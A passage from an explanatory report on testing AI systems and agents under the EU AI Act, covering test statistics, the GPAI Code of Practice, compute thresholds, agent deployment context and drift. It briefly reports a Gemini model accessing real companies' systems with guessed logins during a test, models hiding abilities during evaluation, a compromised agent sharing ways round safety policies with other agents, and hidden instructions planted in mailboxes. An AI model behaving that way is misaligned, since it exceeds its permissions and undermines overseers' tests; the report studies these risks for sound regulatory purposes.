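To narrow the range, the tester has to run cases of the missing types or defend an assumption about them. If the employer could show that the agent summarises hearings at least as well as it ranks applicants, the lower end would rise to 68%. A provider that publishes 87.5% has made a much stronger assumption, usually without stating it. Publishing the success rate for each task would be more honest, because each customer could then apply its own mix of tasks and see which of them were not tested.

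### When a test finds no failures

Some failures should almost never happen, such as an agent emailing an applicant's medical details to a stranger. A tester checking for these usually hopes to find none and needs to know what that result proves.

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives exact limits of 0.57% after 520 clean runs and 0.14% after 2,100. At a failure rate of 0.57%, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a month would fail 57 times a month, so 520 clean runs don't rule out a serious problem.

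By the calculation in *CORE-RL* (2026), about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, while 95% confidence requires 59.

The rule assumes independent runs, and repeated runs of the same case aren't independent. Tunctürk and colleagues asked three models to extract official hazard warnings for nine chemicals, ten times per chemical. They note that the 267 usable runs are equivalent to somewhere between 9 and 267 independent cases. The upper bound on the best model's failure probability was 3.6% when they treated every run as independent and 33.5% when they counted each chemical once. An employer that runs the agent 300 times on the same folder of CVs should expect a similar problem.

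The limit also applies only to the population the tester sampled. Kaur shows that a clean result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment unless the tester adds an assumption that links the test results to deployment. In the worst case, all the failures are in requests that the test almost never includes.

### How the combinations multiply

An overall rate can hide a bad result for one group, as with the returning nurses, so a careful tester would like a separate result for each combination of conditions. If the office agent has 6 user groups, 10 tools, 4 permission levels, 5 languages and 3 modes of human oversight, there are 6 × 10 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 3,600 combinations, each called a *test cell*.

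Showing a failure rate below 1% in every cell would take about 300 runs without a failure in each, or 1.08 million in total. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, likewise calls for a few hundred runs per cell to support a claim of less than 1% damage. Computers can run many tests in parallel, but people would need 90,000 hours to check the results at five minutes each.

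A tester might instead run each cell once. If all 3,600 runs succeed, the average failure rate across the cells is probably below 0.1%. But for any single cell, one clean run shows only that the failure rate is below 95%. If the agent failed half the time for Polish-speaking recruiters with permission to send email, the test would have an even chance of missing it.

Many of these cells will be impossible or unimportant, but a real agent also has more than five conditions that vary. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) accepts that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include models' sensitivity to small changes in input and how quickly developers change their systems.

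### Choosing which cases to run

Testers have several practical ways to reduce the number of runs, and each gives up some information.

*Risk-based selection* concentrates on the cells where a failure would be most harmful or most likely. The employer could pick 12 cells, all involving decisions about applicants or permission to send email, and run 300 cases in each. This takes 3,600 runs, as many as running every cell once, but provides much stronger evidence about the chosen cells and none about the other 3,588. The method also depends on someone thinking of the right risks, and a provider that has never considered hiring won't choose cells that involve it.

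With *stratified sampling*, the tester divides the population into groups, samples each one and weights the results by each group's share of use. The tester can take more cases from small but important groups, such as parents returning to work, because the weighting corrects for this. Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling and note that a small, well-designed set can be more valid than a large one. Stratified sampling suits the employer best if the employer knows its groups and their shares of use. Each group needs enough cases, so the tester can include only a few groups and loses some detail.

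*Worst-case search* means looking for failures on purpose, as red teams do. Zhao compares it to a driving lesson, in which the instructor repeats difficult manoeuvres, and compares a reliability test to the driving exam. Search is the best of these methods for finding faults to fix, but it doesn't show how often those faults will cause failures in use. In a study of nine IBM software products that Zhao cites, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

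Red-teaming that finds nothing can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable if the red-teamers are good enough. Kaur considers a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. But the evaluator has to estimate both percentages, for instance by first running the campaign against a model known to be unsafe. Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the results of such checks. Kaur also warns that an expert who adapts each of 100 prompts to the previous reply has run one trial, not 100.

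*Simulated users* are language models that play the part of people, such as a recruiter who asks for a ranking and then changes the criteria. They make it inexpensive to test long conversations in many languages, but they may behave unlike real users in ways the tester doesn't notice. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 language models with human survey respondents. The models usually got the direction of major effects right, but even the best scored 0.81 for realism, about the same as a simple statistical model (0.82) and below real people's answers (0.89). The study doesn't support replacing a human sample with these models. Filling in a survey is different from working with an agent, but a simulated recruiter probably needs at least as much checking against real recruiters.

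An employer with 5,000 test runs available could combine these methods, for example by using 3,000 for a stratified sample, 1,500 for five high-risk cells and 500 for a search for failures. It should report the three results separately, because the stratified sample can estimate the failure rate in use, while a rate calculated from all 5,000 runs would not describe any real population.

### Choices that statistics cannot settle

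Someone still has to decide which cases belong in the target population. If the provider excludes ranking applicants because its manual doesn't mention hiring, only drafting and scheduling remain, in equal shares. The calculated success rate in actual use is then (95% + 80%) / 2, or 87.5%, the same as in the provider's original test. The calculation is correct, but it leaves out 40% of what the employer does with the agent.

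The success rate also depends on the unit counted. The 72.5% figure counts every request equally, but a draft might affect one person, a meeting two and a ranking 200. Counted by people affected, the success rate is about 50%, because almost everyone affected is an applicant. An employer who wants to save staff time has reason to count requests, while an applicant would prefer to count people. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes its own task weights as "not uniquely correct", and the same is true of any set of weights for the office agent.

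The tester also needs a definition of success. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) distinguishes whether test tasks resemble actual use from whether the scoring tracks the outcome that matters. For rankings, that outcome includes fairness. NTIA, a US government agency, says that what counts as problematic discrimination is a normative question that the law and norms of each field, such as employment, will determine.

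The hardest weighting question is how much rare but serious harms should count. The Princeton researchers point out that standard accuracy measures treat all failures alike, although a system that fails rarely but catastrophically may be less acceptable than one that often fails harmlessly. Zhao proposes grading failures by severity and setting a separate limit for serious ones, such as a rate below 2.5% with 95% confidence. Someone still has to decide which failures are serious and what the limit should be.

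Kaur shows how such a judgement determines the size of a test. The regulator has to decide how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay release unnecessarily, and a formula then gives the number of clean runs needed before approval. Suppose the regulator sets that factor at 100, initially thinks the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and defines the "acceptable" harm rate as half the "unsafe" one. It then needs 915 clean runs if "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 if it means 0.01%.

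The choice between two versions of the office agent can depend on the same judgement. Suppose version A produces a poor draft in 8% of requests and wrongly sends a rejection letter in 0.1%, while version B produces a poor draft in 4% and wrongly sends a rejection letter in 0.3%. Version B is better only if a wrongful rejection is less than 20 times as bad as a poor draft. A recruiter who spends the day correcting drafts and an applicant who needs the job could reasonably disagree about whether it is.

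## How general-purpose models are tested before their uses are known

The sampling methods in the previous section require a description of the cases users will bring, which the company that trained the office agent's model can't provide. It may supply the same model to thousands of businesses, including a hospital, a games studio and the office agent's provider, and many of their products don't exist yet when training ends. The AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply to the model and not to the products that other companies build on it. Nearly every developer has to document its model, and developers of the most powerful models also have to test them for a few very severe risks.

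### Duties of model developers

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare two sets of documents. The first describes how the developer trained, tested and evaluated the model, and authorities can request it. The second is for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The developer may protect its trade secrets when providing this information.

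Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents of the second set. These include the tasks the developer intends the model to perform and the types of system it can be built into, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. For a model that handles almost any text, truthful entries could be "general language tasks" and "assistants and agents". The office agent's provider would learn very little about ranking applicants from these entries.

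Article 53 requires developers to document their evaluation results but doesn't specify what to evaluate. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to produce either set of documents unless the model has *systemic risk*, the Act's term for risks that are specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation.

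CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the four duties that Article 55 adds for these models. Developers must evaluate the model to identify and mitigate systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks more generally, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

The duties for new models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that builds on a model can complain to the Commission's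 AI Office if it believes the developer has broken the rules, for instance by supplying inadequate documents.

### Risk scenarios in place of a deployment context

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to carry out these duties. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, while others must show the Commission how else they comply and may face more requests for information.

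The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, hosts an online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers systemic risk. In a statement included there, the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the chapter's duties. A recital limits the chapter to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and not AI systems", although these providers should also consider the software around the model as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

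Under Measure 2.1, the developer identifies the risks. It must always include four that Appendix 1.4 specifies:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Under Measure 2.2, the developer writes scenarios for each risk, and under Measure 3.3 it uses them to model how the harm could happen. Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, though a word such as "moderate" is enough.

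An invented scenario for the third risk could be that five criminals with ordinary hacking skills use the model to shut down a regional power network. The developer can derive a test from this. It builds a simulated network, gives the model the tools that such a group could get, and records how far the attack goes. The scenario does the job that the intended purpose does for the nursing software:

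| | High-risk system | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Intended purpose | Risk scenario |
| Example | Ranking applicants for nursing posts | Criminals attacking a power network |
| Test conditions | Data that represent the setting | Tools and effort that bring out the model's abilities |
| Pass mark | Metrics and thresholds set by the provider | Risk tiers set by the developer |

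A rare scenario can be worth testing. If one request in ten million comes from someone planning a catastrophic attack, a random sample of 10,000 requests would almost certainly miss it, but the developer still needs to know whether the model could help. Starting from the harm is therefore a sensible way to test for rare catastrophes, but it doesn't show what ordinary use looks like.

Unfair treatment of job applicants might be one of the scenarios, because Measure 2.1 requires developers to look beyond the four specified risks, and non-discrimination is among the examples they must draw on. But Appendix 1.2 describes a systemic risk as "specific to high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models, and a small, outdated model can rank applicants unfairly too. A developer that prefers to leave hiring out therefore has a good textual reason to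 do so, although one could argue that only advanced models make automated hiring practical on a huge scale.

### Matching the expected use

Appendix 3.2 is the part of the Code closest to a deployment context. It covers *elicitation*, which means bringing out everything a model can do. Developers do this with better prompts, extra tools, further training or more computing time per answer. The main aim is to avoid underestimating the model, including when it hides an ability during a test.

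The Appendix sets two minimum levels. The developer must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in its scenario, so when it tests the power network scenario, it can't assume that attackers will stop after one question. It must also "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)". Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it work through a task in steps.

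The developer infers the expected use from any product in which someone plans or is considering using the model. It also considers any product that already uses a similar model, if it knows about the product and "cannot exclude a similar use". If a developer knows that competitors' models already run in office agents with access to email, it should generally test its own model with comparable access. This is a good rule because it stops developers from testing only a bare chatbot when they know customers will build agents. However, it covers only products the developer knows about, which gives developers a reason not to ask customers much about their products.

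The rule is also narrow. Its examples are tools and software, and it doesn't mention users, the people affected or human oversight. The match is also meant to show the most a model can do, which can differ greatly from how well it usually works.

Pass@5, a common measure, counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' practices with Appendix 3.2, mentions pass@5 results from tests on weapons risks. If a model succeeds in 60% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. This is the relevant figure if an attacker can keep trying. The chance that all five attempts succeed is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, which matters more to an employer that needs five rankings and can't tell which ones are wrong.

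Appendix 3.1 also requires external validity. According to the Code's glossary, this means that results should be usable "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A developer can show this by documenting how its test environment differs from the real world, much as NIST's Playbook suggests. Only differences that affect the severe risks count here, so a developer need not record, for example, that its test contained no scanned CVs.

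Even the severe risks don't yet have a full set of good tests. A report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends adding safety benchmarks to tests of what a model can do, because capability alone doesn't show how much harm is likely, but it describes those benchmarks as still in development.

### Who chooses the scenarios

The developer chooses its own scenarios. Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" but doesn't fix their number or level of detail. Under Measure 4.1, the developer also defines the risk tiers, adds a safety margin and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though it must justify these choices. Measure 3.1 mentions expert panels and community consultations, but only as examples of ways to gather information.

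METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers sample scenarios and tiers that developers can customise, and notes that the Code doesn't prescribe them. Practice differs between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes how Anthropic maps possible attackers, their methods and the resulting harms, and separately maps the threats to the deployed system. It found no public safety framework for some other developers.

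Under Measure 8.1, the person in charge of a product can also own its risk, and the measure gives the Head of Product as an example. To satisfy the measure in the standard way, a large company also appoints an executive from outside research and product development to support and monitor the work. The European Commission's legal analysis *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) identifies Measure 8.1 as the part of this commitment that most needs clarification and provides a checklist for it.

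Appendix 3.5 requires independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer looks early for qualified evaluators and finds none. These evaluators can catch a badly run test, but they have less influence over which scenarios are chosen, because Appendix 3.2 ties the required effort to the scenarios the developer wrote.

The AI Office is better placed to object. By the time a model goes on sale, the developer normally has to give the Office a report that covers "how the model has been used and is expected to be used" (Measure 7.1) and explains "uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used" (Measure 7.3). An official who read that the developer expected the model to be used in chat assistants could ask why it hadn't considered agents. The developer has to update the report if material changes in the model's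 use, or in the products that contain it, undermine the developer's case that the risks are acceptable. The public gets at most a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks (Measure 10.2).

Checking such reports takes skilled staff. The experts who led the chapter's drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier developments.

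A harmonised standard could eventually settle some of these choices, but according to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had not requested any standards on general-purpose models as of 21 October 2026. It presents the Code as a comparable tool, but only a harmonised standard would give developers the presumption of conformity.

### The one-third threshold

Companies often change a model before selling a product based on it, and some changes could make the developer's evaluation out of date. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that changes a model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computing power as an indicator, so a company counts as a provider if its modification takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original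 model.

For many large language models, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold is 6 × 10²⁴. Suppose the office agent's provider trains this model further on 100,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each. That takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the provider would need 50,000 times as much to reach the threshold.

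A company can't reach the threshold by adding new instructions and tools, because this uses no computing power for training. The provider could transform the deployment context without any training by telling the model to score applicants, connecting it to the employer's mailbox and letting it send rejection letters without human approval.

If a company doesn't know how much computing power the original training took and can't estimate it, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for others. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, but it also takes on the Article 55 duties if the original model had systemic risk.

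The Commission set the rule partly because it expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly and involve a lot of new data, and because it considers that the original developer could not reasonably foresee the effect on systemic risk. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened" (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*). According to the guidelines, the criterion is mainly forward-looking, and few modifications may meet it today.

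The threshold is a reasonable way to decide whether a company has in effect made a new model, but it doesn't reliably show whether the old evaluation still applies. A small amount of further training can weaken a model's refusals, which is why Appendix 3.3 requires the original developer to test its safeguards against attacks that use such training.

The rules also treat the same change differently depending on who makes it. The Code's glossary counts a model "with access to different tools" as a different version, and under Measure 7.6, the original developer may have to update its report when the model gets new tools. A customer that adds the same tools doesn't become a provider of the model. The original developer may still have to update its report, but only if it learns what the customer did. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines,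 suggests that developers will have to consider adding licence terms on modifications, for instance to obtain information about performance. Whether the developer finds out about a change therefore depends largely on contracts.

The office agent's provider remains responsible for its product as a system. If the agent is high-risk, the provider has to test it for its intended purpose, regardless of how much computing power is involved.

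### What a model evaluation leaves untested

Suppose the model inside the office agent passes every evaluation under the Code. The provider can be somewhat more confident that its agent won't help anyone attack a power network, but still doesn't know whether the agent confuses two applicants with the same surname or ranks parents lower after a career break. Both depend on the provider's instructions, how the agent reads CVs, and the recruiter.

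Sun and colleagues define a model as its trained parameters and architecture, so instructions and databases belong to the system. In the AlienChat case, additions at the system level led a model to produce obscene material. Sun and colleagues also discuss Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, which the country's data protection authority imposed over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but the data may have remained embedded in the model. Testing only the model can therefore miss faults introduced at the system level, and faults in the model can remain after the product is repaired.

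Documentation only partly solves this problem. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that companies may keep what they know confidential or not realise they have created a risk. Some risks also arise only when components from different companies work together, so no company could have documented them beforehand.

The model's developer might warn in its documentation that the model "may reflect biases in its training data". The employer can't tell from this whether the agent will disadvantage applicants for clerical jobs in its own offices. A more specific warning, such as lower accuracy on scanned documents, would help because the provider could then test the agent on scans. But if the developer has never heard of the employer, it can't describe a recruiter there who reads only the top ten CVs.

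Model evaluations are meant to test for severe risks common to many uses, rather than risks specific to one use. The developer is the right tester for these common risks because it has the model, the specialists and the computing power. It would be wasteful for a thousand product companies to each test whether the same model can help make a biological weapon. Strong elicitation also makes the results easier to transfer to products, because if a model fails at a task with excellent tools and many attempts, a product with fewer tools will probably fail too.

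This reply is convincing for the four specified risks, as long as the developer's tests were strong enough and nobody later adds much better tools. It doesn't work for fairness or reliability, because a good result under favourable conditions doesn't carry over to worse ones, so someone has to test the product as well. EU law requires this mainly for high-risk systems. If the office agent isn't classed as high-risk, the developer may have spent weeks testing the model for cyberattacks, but the AI Act doesn't require anyone to test how the agent ranks applicants.

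## What counts as the deployment context of an AI agent

Suppose the office agent's provider decides to test how it ranks applicants, though no law requires this. For the nursing software, describing the applicants, posts, CVs and recruiter covered most of the relevant context. The office agent also searches mailboxes, sends messages and chooses its own next step, so the provider has to describe what the agent can access and change as well as what it reads.

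An agent's results can change a lot when only the people around it change. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting prices. After some improvements, Claude did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the Wall Street Journal tried the improved system in its building, Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and bought live fish. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but the results from Anthropic's offices would have been a very poor guide to the results at the newspaper.

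### What the description should include

A description of an agent's deployment context starts with the goal, because the agent chooses its own steps towards it. An agent has few choices to make if a recruiter asks it to rank 200 applicants, but if she asks it to fill the post by Friday, it might drop applicants whose referees are slow to reply. Testing the agent only on the ranking task would not show this.

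Tools are the functions an agent can call, such as searching a mailbox or creating a calendar entry. If the employer adds web search, the agent could look up the applicants and find that one of them is pregnant. A test without web search can't show whether knowing this would affect how the agent ranks her.

Permissions determine what the agent may do with each tool. If a recruiter's agent can only read the mailbox and write drafts, a mistaken rejection remains a draft unless the recruiter sends it. If the agent can send email itself, the applicant receives the rejection. The same error rate may be acceptable for drafts but far too high for sent emails.

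The connected systems matter because of what they contain and who else can write to them. Testers choose the messages in a test mailbox, but strangers can also send messages to a real one and hide instructions to the agent in them. Even specialists can misjudge what an agent can reach. Soares reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that a Gemini model accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test at Google. It had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

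Some of those systems may contain other agents. Suppose a job portal's agent summarises each CV before the office agent sees it. If an update makes the portal's agent leave out part-time work, the office agent's rankings will change even though nobody has modified the office agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which a compromised agent shared ways around safety policies with other agents. They also point out that ISO/IEC 42005, the international guidance on impact assessment, has no method for identifying people affected only by a subordinate agent.

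Many tests start the agent with an empty memory. After six months of use, the agent may have stored a note that this recruiter prefers people with unbroken careers, and it may then rank the same 200 CVs differently. To test for that, testers have to load the agent with a realistic memory first.

Task length matters because errors accumulate, as in the earlier example of a five-step job. By the same calculation, an agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete only 37% of hundred-step jobs. A good result on short jobs is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will perform on long ones. Longer jobs also allow more possible sequences of tool calls, with about 60 million for just ten steps and six tools.

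Human approval can change how much harm an agent does by a factor of ten. Suppose the agent drafts wrongful rejection letters for 2% of job applicants. If a recruiter reads every letter and catches 90% of these mistakes, 0.2% of applicants receive a wrongful rejection. If she has 200 letters to approve before lunch and catches only half of the mistakes, the figure is 1%. If the employer turns approval off, it is 2%. Nannini and colleagues argue that checking afterwards isn't enough for irreversible actions, such as sending an email, if the remaining risk would be unacceptable.

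Finally, the description should include people who never use the agent but are affected by it, such as applicants, their referees and colleagues whose meetings it moves. They can't correct the agent, and its users may not notice when it harms these people. If the employer starts using the agent to recruit apprentices, some applicants will be under 18, and a test on adults' CVs won't show how it treats them.

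The employer can change most of these things in a settings menu, without retraining the model or telling the provider.

### Nine kinds of agent and the laws they trigger

Nearly all current agents share one basic design, a language model that calls tools. In an April 2026 legal analysis, Nannini and colleagues argue that the design is therefore a poor guide to which rules apply. They argue that the rules depend instead on the field an agent works in, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects. They sort common agents into nine categories, shown here with some of the EU rules each can trigger. "Transparency" means the AI Act's duties to tell people they are dealing with AI and to mark generated content.

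| Kind of agent | Example of an action | Rules it can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Processing a refund | Transparency, data protection |
| Recruitment | Ranking candidates | High-risk duties, limits on automated decisions |
| Coding | Deploying code | Transparency, product cybersecurity |
| Finance | Triggering a payment | Data protection, high-risk duties if it assesses creditworthiness |
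| Sales and marketing | Writing to potential customers | Transparency, data protection, privacy of communications |
| Research | Summarising documents from the web | Transparency, copyright |
| IT operations | Restarting a service | Network security, high-risk duties for critical infrastructure |
| Healthcare | Suggesting a diagnosis | Medical-device law, high-risk duties |
| Personal assistant | Drafting replies to email | Transparency, data protection |

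When the recruiter asks the office agent for a ranking, it goes from being a personal assistant to doing a recruitment agent's work, with the same model and tools. Nannini and colleagues treat an agent that screens CVs as high-risk regardless of how its provider describes the technology, but a footnote leaves open whether this includes a general platform that customers decide on their own to use for hiring. The Commission's draft rule, published six weeks later, makes the answer depend largely on how broadly the provider presents the product.

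### Platforms that can't predict their uses

Some companies sell agent platforms to which customers connect their own tools, so they may not know what those tools are or what the platform will be used for. Nannini and colleagues say these companies can either restrict the platform's intended purpose both by contract and technically, for example by blocking connections to recruitment software, or design the platform for the most demanding legal class they can foresee.

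If it does neither, a customer's high-risk use could leave the company with the duties of a high-risk provider, or at least a duty to help the customer comply. In their view, a general statement that the product is "not intended for high-risk use" isn't enough if its tools make such uses easy.

Both options are hard to carry out. Filters can't reliably tell CVs from suppliers' offers, and a test plan covering every high-risk use would be enormous. As a compromise, a company could let customers connect only tools from a catalogue that it has tested. Customers would lose some of the flexibility they are paying for, and the company still might not know what people ask its agents to do, but it would know what the agents can do.

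### An inventory of actions

Nannini and colleagues recommend that every provider make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it can access or generate, the systems it connects to and the people whose rights it can affect. The provider then asks four questions about each tool:

- Does it process personal data?
- Does it work with a connected product, such as a smart meter?
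- Does it publish or moderate content on an online platform?
- Does it operate in a regulated sector, such as medicine or finance?

Together, the answers show which laws apply besides the AI Act. For example, the office agent's email tool processes personal data, so data protection law applies.

The inventory is a good start, and any provider could draw one up from its own software. But the four questions would probably not reveal that the agent is used for hiring, because it opens CVs and invoices with the same document reader. A ranking of candidates also isn't an external action, since it is only text on a screen until someone acts on it. So the provider also has to list the tasks people give the agent, and that list is much harder to complete.

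The paper partly does this by linking each action to a type of decision, a business process and a field of work. An email that rejects an applicant would then need closer oversight than one that reschedules a lunch. This requires software that can identify which process an email belongs to.

An inventory of tools can also go out of date while the agent is working, because some agents find and connect to new tools by themselves. The provider's assessment then no longer matches the tools the product uses. The companies that run those tools fall almost entirely outside the AI Act, so the provider often has no contractual or legal right to demand information from them.

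### Drift and substantial modification

*Drift* is a gradual change in how a system behaves after release. The stored note about unbroken careers is an example. In January, the agent fairly ranks parents who are returning to work. The recruiter keeps correcting its lists, and the agent keeps storing her preferences. By July it ranks those parents lower, even though nobody has changed the model, the code or the manual.

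For a high-risk system, the legal question is whether this is a *substantial modification*, which requires the provider to repeat the conformity assessment. Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change after the sale is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues apply this definition to three situations:

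- *Planned adaptation* is not a substantial modification. An agent may choose among documented tools or look things up in a database, provided that the provider tested and documented this behaviour.
- *Continued learning* may be one. If the provider retrains the model on customers' data without having planned for it, the resulting changes may require a new assessment.
- *Emergent drift* is the hardest to classify. The agent may combine tools in ways that nobody expected, or its memory may slowly change what it does.

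The change in the July rankings probably counts as a substantial modification if the provider never considered what memory would do and the agent no longer meets the requirements. But the change happened continuously, so it has no date. The idea of modification in EU product law was developed for separate events, such as a software update, and Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. Each customer's agent also has a different memory, so a provider that sold one product to 500 customers in January may be responsible for 500 slightly different ones by July.

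The Act also exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. This is reasonable for planned updates, but it encourages a provider to write that its agent "adapts to user preferences" and then treat almost any drift as planned. Authorities should expect the documentation to state how much the results may change.

Detecting drift takes more data than one might expect. Suppose that in a test of 400 cases, the agent ranked 90% of suitable applicants in the top half. A drop to 84% in a later check could easily be chance if the check covered 100 cases, but almost certainly isn't if it covered 1,000.

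The provider then needs to find the cause. Nannini and colleagues recommend regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, continuous monitoring, and preset limits that trigger a reassessment. The provider could use the snapshots to run the same 1,000 CVs through the January and July versions and see whether the memory made the difference. Without snapshots, it can't tell drift from ordinary variation between runs, or trace the drift to a cause.

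They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace can't lawfully go on sale in the EU, because its provider can't show that the agent still meets the requirements on accuracy, logging, human oversight and monitoring. They describe this as current law, but they wrote before the EU postponed the high-risk duties, so it can't apply before December 2027. The conclusion also rests on their reading of the Act, and no court has ruled on it.

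This reading is persuasive and less drastic than it sounds. A provider can prevent much of the drift by fixing the model version and the tool list and by clearing the memory after each job. The agent would be less convenient, but its test results would stay relevant for longer.

### What carmakers do

Carmakers have a more developed way to describe where a product should work. They specify an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions for which they have designed an automated driving system. The definition in J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, covers geography, weather, time of day, traffic and road features. Another standard, ISO 34503, gives manufacturers a common structure for describing these conditions.

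Authorities can enforce a deployment context through regulation, as with UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping. When it took effect in 2021, it allowed these systems to operate only at up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier separating opposing traffic. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h.

The manufacturer declares the conditions for its own system within these limits, and an approval authority examines the evidence and has the car tested before it is sold. When the car is about to leave those conditions, it must signal the driver to take over and, if the driver doesn't respond, bring itself to a stop. The nursing software's provider writes a comparable description, but no authority approves it, and the software doesn't have to stop when a hospital uses it to rank porters.

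Several of these limits have close equivalents for the office agent:

| Limit on a car | Closest limit on the office agent | Can software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted roads | Accounts and folders it can open | Yes |
| Maximum speed | Emails per hour, steps per task | Yes |
| Weather | Languages, quality of scans | Partly |
| Handing control to the driver | Asking for approval before sending | Yes, but not the reviewer's attention |
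| None | Content of the task | Unreliably |

Access limits work only if the provider or employer enforces them outside the model. Nannini and colleagues point out that an instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. If an agent has read-only access to a mailbox, it can't use that access to send email, whatever its instructions.

The comparison with a car fails on the content of the task. A car drives the same way whether its passenger is going to the office or to a job interview, so the manufacturer can leave the purpose of the journey out of the description. But the purpose of the office agent's task determines whether sorting 200 documents is harmless. The agent's software also has to infer from the text whether a task is about hiring, whereas a car can measure its speed directly. Tight permissions don't solve this, because an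 agent that can only read files can still rank 200 job applicants.

Providers could still borrow the format. The office agent's manual could list the permitted accounts, tools, languages and approval points, and specify what the agent does when a request falls outside them. Testers could then check requests at or beyond these limits as well as routine ones. For instance, they could give a CV in Polish to an agent meant for English and German, and record whether it asks for help or ranks the applicant anyway.

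### Official guidance on agents

The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that the rules for AI systems and models already apply to agents, but it calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary". The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate it as having systemic risk. The AI Office has invited bids for technical assistance that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents. The provider of a high-risk agent writes the description, as for any other high-risk system. The Act doesn't require anyone to write a comparable description for other agents.

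According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority published guidance on agents in February 2026, under which the organisation that deploys an agent and determines its purposes remains responsible for how it handles personal data. The guidance also adopts a "rule of 2". Without human oversight, an agent shouldn't combine all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. The office agent combines them if it reads strangers' CVs, has access to staff files and sends rejections by itself.

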